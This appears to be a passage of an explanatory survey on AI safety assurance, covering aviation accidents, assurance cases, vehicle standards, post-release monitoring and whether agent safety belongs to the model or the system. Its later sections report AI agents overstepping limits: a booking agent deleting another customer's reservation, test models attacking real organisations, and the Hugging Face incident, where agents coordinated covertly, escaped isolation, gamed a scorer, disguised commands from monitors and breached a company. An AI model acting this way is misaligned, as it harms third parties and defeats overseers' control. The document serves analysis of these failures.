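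Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems*, surveyed accidents and incidents in which these checks would have mattered. The US aviation regulator sponsored the work, and Leveson was one of the researchers. In 2008, a unit that measures the aircraft's movement through the air on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false spikes in the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The flight control system responded by pitching the nose down abruptly. Fifty-three people went to hospital, 12 with serious injuries.

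The fault was in one component, but Wilkinson and colleagues also see a design error in the flight control system, which did not adequately check whether incoming data were plausible. They find that components receiving bad data in such accidents typically respond exactly as required, as also happened on Mars Polar Lander. In a modular case, "the angle-of-attack data are correct or marked as invalid" would have been an away goal of the flight control module, and a reviewer could have asked what happens when it is false.

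The survey also warns that two subsystems may interpret the same data differently. The team that writes a contract may use "distance to the obstacle" to mean distance from the sensor, while the team that reads it takes the phrase to mean distance from the bumper. On a car with a roof-mounted sensor, the two distances could differ by two metres.

### Bloomfield and Rushby on systems that use AI

In aviation, errors of this kind seem to be a bigger problem than failures to meet a specification. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, say that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify a system against its safety requirements. They blame requirements that did not cover every hazard. Their most serious example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not addressed the danger of a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor.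 They give no list of accidents to support their sweeping claim, but it fits the Qantas case.

Learned components add a second problem, because engineers cannot verify them in the usual way either. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), a two-page position paper, argues that since engineers do not know exactly how a neural network works, they should treat it as an untrusted black box and add external checks, as in runtime assurance. How good the checks must be depends on the harm that the particular system can do, which nobody can work out from the network alone.

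Bloomfield and Rushby arrange systems by how much of the work AI does. In a self-driving car, conventional engineering surrounds the learned parts, and the old methods carry over with little change. In a product made of a large language model and a thin layer of other software, developers tend to put the safeguards into the model itself, through further training or instructions. Bloomfield and Rushby think this provides little credible assurance, because such a model has a huge number of defects, each too rare to find and remove. They want regulators to ask for assurance cases about deployed systems and to require, or at least encourage, external monitoring and diverse components in high-risk uses.

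Their recommendation depends on good checkers. They admit that a checker for perception may need AI, and ask for checkers that are "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". Such checkers are plausible where checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a conventional program can quickly confirm that a proposed route stays on open roads, regardless of how the route was found. They are much less plausible for pedestrian detection, where the checker has to solve much the same problem as the detector.

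The argument is also a stronger case for external checks than against improving models. If a guard stops 99 of every 100 dangerous outputs, halving the number the model produces still halves the number that get through.

### Cases that argue for the answer their writers want

Leveson has long objected that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Engineers who have to argue that their system is safe will look for evidence that it is, so she would rather have them try to show that it is unsafe. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

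Advocates of assurance cases have partly accepted the criticism. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* requires engineers to consider counterclaims and to continue until no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the possible defeaters (reasons to doubt a case) and suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. They also held two workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates.

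These measures help only if the people who raise doubts have no stake in the answer. A team under pressure to release a product can fill a page with defeaters that it already knows how to answer. Testing is open to the same bias, since a team that wants to pass can choose easy tests. An assurance case at least leaves a written argument that opponents can attack, if the company lets them see it.

### What the main claim should cover

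A sound argument can still support too narrow a claim, a point Philip Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen make in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Car safety standards mostly require engineers to identify hazards and reduce the risk from each to an acceptable level, on the assumption that a human driver will deal with the rest. Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless car must also cope with situations nobody listed, stay within its operating limits, fit in with other road users and emergency services, obey the law, and observe ethical limits on how it distributes risk.

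Koopman and Widen define risk to include patterns of losses as well as individual losses, and they treat a system as safe only if it meets all its safety constraints, some of which are unrelated to total risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers in a city injure 100 pedestrians a year, 2 of them in wheelchairs. Robotaxis replace the drivers and injure 20 a year, 6 of them in wheelchairs. Total injuries have fallen by 80 per cent, so a safety case based on total risk would succeed. But injuries to people in wheelchairs have tripled, and under Koopman and Widen's definition a regulator could treat this as a safety failure in itself.

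The wider definition is closer to what people expect of a driver, but it is harder to verify. Waymo's analysis contains only 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, far too few to reveal whether one group is at greater risk. Engineers would have to look for such a pattern in tests of the detector, then argue that this component's results predict how the car behaves on the street. Some of the constraints, such as obeying a police officer's signals, are easier to verify because engineers can write and test them like other requirements.

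### Standards for the component and for the vehicle

Four recent documents give guidance on assuring automated vehicles or the learned components in vehicles and aircraft, and they differ in how much of the system they cover.

| Document | Publication | Subject | Duties for the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | First edition 2020 | Autonomous vehicles and similar products | A safety case for the complete product, including its maintenance and use |
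| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | Vehicles with automated driving systems | Guidance on design, verification and validation of the complete driving system |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | AI components in road vehicles | Few, since it starts from safety requirements that engineers have already derived for the vehicle |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | In development when Christensen and colleagues wrote in 2026 | Learned components in aviation | Few, since aviation has separate processes for the aircraft and its systems |

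UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write, is the standard that most explicitly requires a system-level argument. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an example of a trend towards standards that set objectives without prescribing how to meet them. The company chooses its criteria and defends them in the safety case, which an independent assessor reviews. The standard doesn't set a maximum accident rate or require a particular road test. This suits a technology that changes quickly, but two companies could conform while accepting quite different levels of risk.

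The documents on components are useful only alongside something that covers the whole system. A developer could follow ISO/PAS 8800 carefully and produce a well-documented pedestrian detector for a car whose planner sets speeds too high for the detector.

### Monitoring after release

Engineers have to keep collecting evidence after a system is in use, because testing before release cannot establish very low accident rates and updates keep changing the system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written with defence uses in mind, divides the work into preparing, establishing and maintaining assurance, and calls for a plan at the start that explains how assurance will be maintained.

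Accident counts are a slow way to detect a loss of safety, especially when the accidents are rare. Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles a month at Waymo's published crash rates, and an update doubles those rates. Injury crashes would rise from about 13 a month to 27, which the company would probably notice within weeks. Crashes that kill or seriously injure someone would rise from about 0.2 a month to 0.4, and that increase would take years to detect.

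Engineers can get an earlier warning by monitoring the assumptions in the assurance case. In the example, the company could record every time the detector and the emergency check miss the same object, whether or not the car hits it. The case allows one such miss in 10 million hours, so even a few in a month would refute the claim that the two fail independently, possibly before anyone was hurt. UL 4600 calls for such measurements under the name "safety performance indicators".

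A company can also act on a problem that has not yet caused a crash. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. According to Tucson.com, federal data showed no incidents of that kind involving Waymo cars in Phoenix.

Monitoring cannot show how a system will behave under conditions that have not yet occurred. Before the San Francisco power cut, a record of how quickly Waymo's operators answered requests from its cars would have looked reassuring, because the system had coped with smaller outages. To find the limit in advance, Waymo would have had to simulate a large outage or calculate how many requests its operators could answer.

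Outsiders also need data to verify a system's safety. US regulators require companies to report crashes but generally not mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted 50 likely police-reportable crashes by Cruise's vehicles and 10 by those of Zoox, another robotaxi company, but it could not calculate a meaningful crash rate for either because only Waymo had disclosed how far its cars had driven.

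The owner of a system may not know when it has changed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many AI applications depend on a model run by another company, which may update it without notice. Evidence gathered before the update then describes a model that is no longer in use. They propose linking the claims in a safety case to live measurements, so that a change in the model's behaviour prompts a review. If the supplier agrees to keep the old version running, an owner could also stay on that version and repeat the tests before accepting a new one.

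## Whether the safety of AI agents belongs to the model or the system

A team that builds on another company's model needs to know what it can rely on the model to do. Developers of general-purpose AI often report a score, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses in a test. A model that refuses 99 per cent of them may still be unsafe in a particular application, depending on who uses the model, what data and tools it can access, and who checks the results. This problem is more pressing for AI agents, in which a language model can act through tools, for instance by sending emails or running programs.

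### One email with two uses

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few safety questions can be answered by examining a model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project deadline is close and that the recipient should open the attached document. A colleague could write the same message. The harm comes from the attachment, which the model that wrote the email has no access to.

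The model, its score and its output are the same in both cases, so nobody can determine the harm from them. A model could reliably avoid helping phishers only by refusing to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely mainly on defences where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous links. They also expect a company to recognise misuse more easily from an account's whole history than from each request separately.

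They make an exception for material such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They initially made another for intimate images of people who have not consented, but withdrew it because a model cannot determine whether someone has consented. Even so, they think developers can reasonably block all nudity, since this harms users much less than banning emails would. A rule inside the model can therefore be worthwhile even when the model lacks the context to apply it well.

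In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, so blanket statements are unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't call work on models useless. Cullen mainly discusses where to intervene, which is a separate question from whether a model can be safe by itself.

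### Scores as component properties

Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, and say their argument applies less strongly to accidents. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on disasters in other industries to extend the system view to accidents. The AUC in the title, or area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a model tells two classes apart. Kroll and colleagues treat scores for bias, robustness and alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) as properties of a component, and consider good scores necessary but not sufficient for safety.

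One of their examples is a US healthcare model that helped decide which patients should get extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's treatment to represent how ill the patient was. Black patients spend less on healthcare than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been concerned about bias, but predicting costs more accurately would have reproduced the error.

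A component's good record in one system may also be weak evidence of how it will perform in another. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing defended a new subsystem of the 737 MAX by citing its performance in a military tanker, although the airliner's version worked differently in important ways. A company reasons similarly when it moves a well-tested model from a chatbot into an agent with access to customers' accounts.

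Roel Dobbe, a researcher who applied Leveson's ideas to AI in 2022, adds the problem of divided responsibility. *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) adapts five of his lessons to judge whether an AI system is really open. One lesson is that outsourcing part of the development makes safety goals more elusive and the system harder to regulate. Many agents are developed this way, with one company training the model, another writing its instructions and connecting its tools, and others running the services it uses. Dobbe also warns that a system that is safe at first can become more dangerous over time.

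### A hazard analysis of a calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA, Leveson's method of working back from losses, to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. The agent can list events, change them and send emails. In one example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to the user's colleagues, even though every tool has worked properly and there is no attacker.

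The analysts listed the people the agent affects and what each of them values, then turned these values into possible losses. The user could lose privacy, and colleagues could miss a change to a meeting. From these losses they derived two rules:

1. The details of an event are private from anyone who is not attending it, and so is any information derived from them, unless the user approves.
2. After every change to an event, the agent must send one email to each person attending.

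Doshi and colleagues want separate software to enforce such rules by checking every tool call before it runs. They tested the idea in Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private information when there were no rules. It found none after the rules and required confirmations were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people.

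The test used a mathematical model of the agent, and the researchers have not yet built the enforcement software. The guarantee depends on correct labels for what is private. The two rules can also conflict, because the meeting's new time depends on the private appointment. Read literally, the first rule would block the email that the second requires, so the designers must decide whether the agent may share the new time without asking.

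Doshi and colleagues deliberately chose a narrow agent because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent with a very wide range of tasks. STPA can still be used to examine how people develop and use a broader system. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied it to the processes of developing an AI system and integrating it into use, and found that it could reveal potential sources of harm in both development and operation. They turned their approach into a guideline called PHASE. Analysts can use this kind of analysis to question training decisions, which software cannot assess by checking the tool calls a trained agent attempts.

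### Agents that work around constraints

The main argument for paying attention to the model is that a capable agent trained to complete tasks, unlike other components such as a faulty brake, may try one route after another around the monitor that should contain it. It may also find routes that the designers forgot to block. How the agent tends to act in different situations therefore affects how strong the constraints around it must be.

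Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, retell a case from Australian news reports. A man asked his agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking service did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by removing the first person on the waiting list, and could not put that person back when the man asked it to. That person would have kept their place if the service had checked who was cancelling, or if the agent had not tested the flaw on a real customer.

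The flaw existed before the agent arrived, but few customers would have looked for it. If thousands of customers use agents that probe for such flaws, the gym needs a much more secure booking service than before.

Lu and Bengio also describe incidents in which Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test machines to the internet. In one incident, an older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real. In another, a newer model reached the same conclusion and stopped. The incidents suggest that a different model can change the outcome even when the surrounding system has the same kind of error, although they were not a controlled comparison.

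### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But they could all reach a shared service for installing software, which they used to exchange messages and get onto the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

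*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Greenblatt's summary (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

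Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a secret code. Within four hours, the agents had found a general way to get the codes by cheating. They expected the automatic scorer to reject codes obtained this way, so they spent days trying to make the results look legitimate. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI says its scorer checked only the code, so the attack did not help them.

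### What each side can claim from it

The missing safeguards strongly support the system view. These tests lacked the protections OpenAI uses for customers. In an evaluation OpenAI built afterwards, adding the software and standing instructions from its public product could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. A score for the model alone would not have shown that difference. OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

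OpenAI reached these findings itself, with hindsight, and METR's investigators did not assess the safeguards. The hundredfold reduction also depended on the model as well as its surroundings, because standing instructions help only if the model tends to follow them.

Those who hold that safety belongs to the model can point to what the agents did with the information they had. Some wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task, then carried on. One hesitated but continued after another agent posted a go-ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model lacks context does not explain these cases. Other agents saw the same message board and refused to take part, so access to it did not determine what an agent would do.

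Some agents also worked against the checks on them. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false outputs that agents produced while testing whether they could disguise a command, although the examples the investigators saw were easy to spot. The aviation rule that a learned function's failure must not disable its monitor is harder to meet when the function may tamper with the evidence its monitor relies on.

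A calculation with invented figures shows why both the model and its surroundings matter. Suppose 1,200 agents work separately and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

If the agents cannot communicate, only one or two will usually get out. If they share a message board, the first to escape can release the others. Making each agent 100 times less likely to succeed reduces the probability of any escape from 70 per cent to about 1.2 per cent, but it would return to 70 per cent if a company ran 120,000 such agents. Better training makes the first escape less likely, while keeping the agents apart limits its consequences. The calculation assumes that the agents succeed or fail independently, which may not be true of copies of one model.

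### Sorting failures by level

Lu and Bengio sort the failures in several recent incidents, including this one, by where each mainly arose:

| Level | Failures |
|---|---|
| Model | Cheating on a task; deception |
| System | Inadequate isolation; too much access; weak identity checks; weak permission checks; inadequate monitoring |
| Both | Unauthorised coordination; unclear limits on what is allowed; failure to stop or ask for help |

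They warn that the level shows where a failure mainly lies and does not exclude other causes, as the cheating illustrates. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents' persistence was a disposition of the model, but people had chosen tasks that might have no solution and given the agents a lot of computing time to attempt them.

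Lu and Bengio add that the boundary between component and system is relative. A model with its filters and tools is a system to the team that builds it, but a component to a company that puts it in a larger product. They propose surrounding an agent with several controls, including a separate model, the "Predictor", that estimates the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. Its developers would train it to predict accurately, without rewarding it for the effects of its predictions.

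The paper does not test this arrangement, and Bengio helped to design the Predictor. If the other controls rely on the Predictor's estimates, engineers still need evidence that training has made it honest. A system-level defence can therefore depend on a model's disposition.

### Warnings and training

The company running the test was also part of the system. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled an outage of the shared service in early July did not know how significant this was. They had the service rebuilt, and the tests resumed. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

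Researchers, developers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research had already identified this kind of weakness. They classed system safety assessment as part of risk assessment, alongside tests of what AI systems can do. It includes assessing a company's procedures for responding when a model behaves worryingly, and they noted that audits of such procedures are uncommon. Their agenda classes training methods as development and monitoring as control, so it treats safety as a matter for both the model and the system.

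OpenAI's response also covers both the model and the system. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security. OpenAI is isolating its test machines more strictly and changing how it trains its models. It plans to reward them for recognising a broken or impossible task and stopping safely, and to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their permissions during long tasks. Rewarding models for stopping requires a grader that can tell an impossible task from one the agent has merely abandoned.

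It will also be hard to show that the training has worked. To establish with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 run in 100,000 includes an attempted break-in, OpenAI would need about 300,000 runs with no attempts. The runs would have to resemble real use, and agents that reason about how a test will be scored may behave differently outside it.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether a developer's remedies would address the cause. OpenAI has found that a training run that contributed to the main model rewarded complex cheating, which became more common during the run. The company says this may have contributed to the model's behaviour in July.
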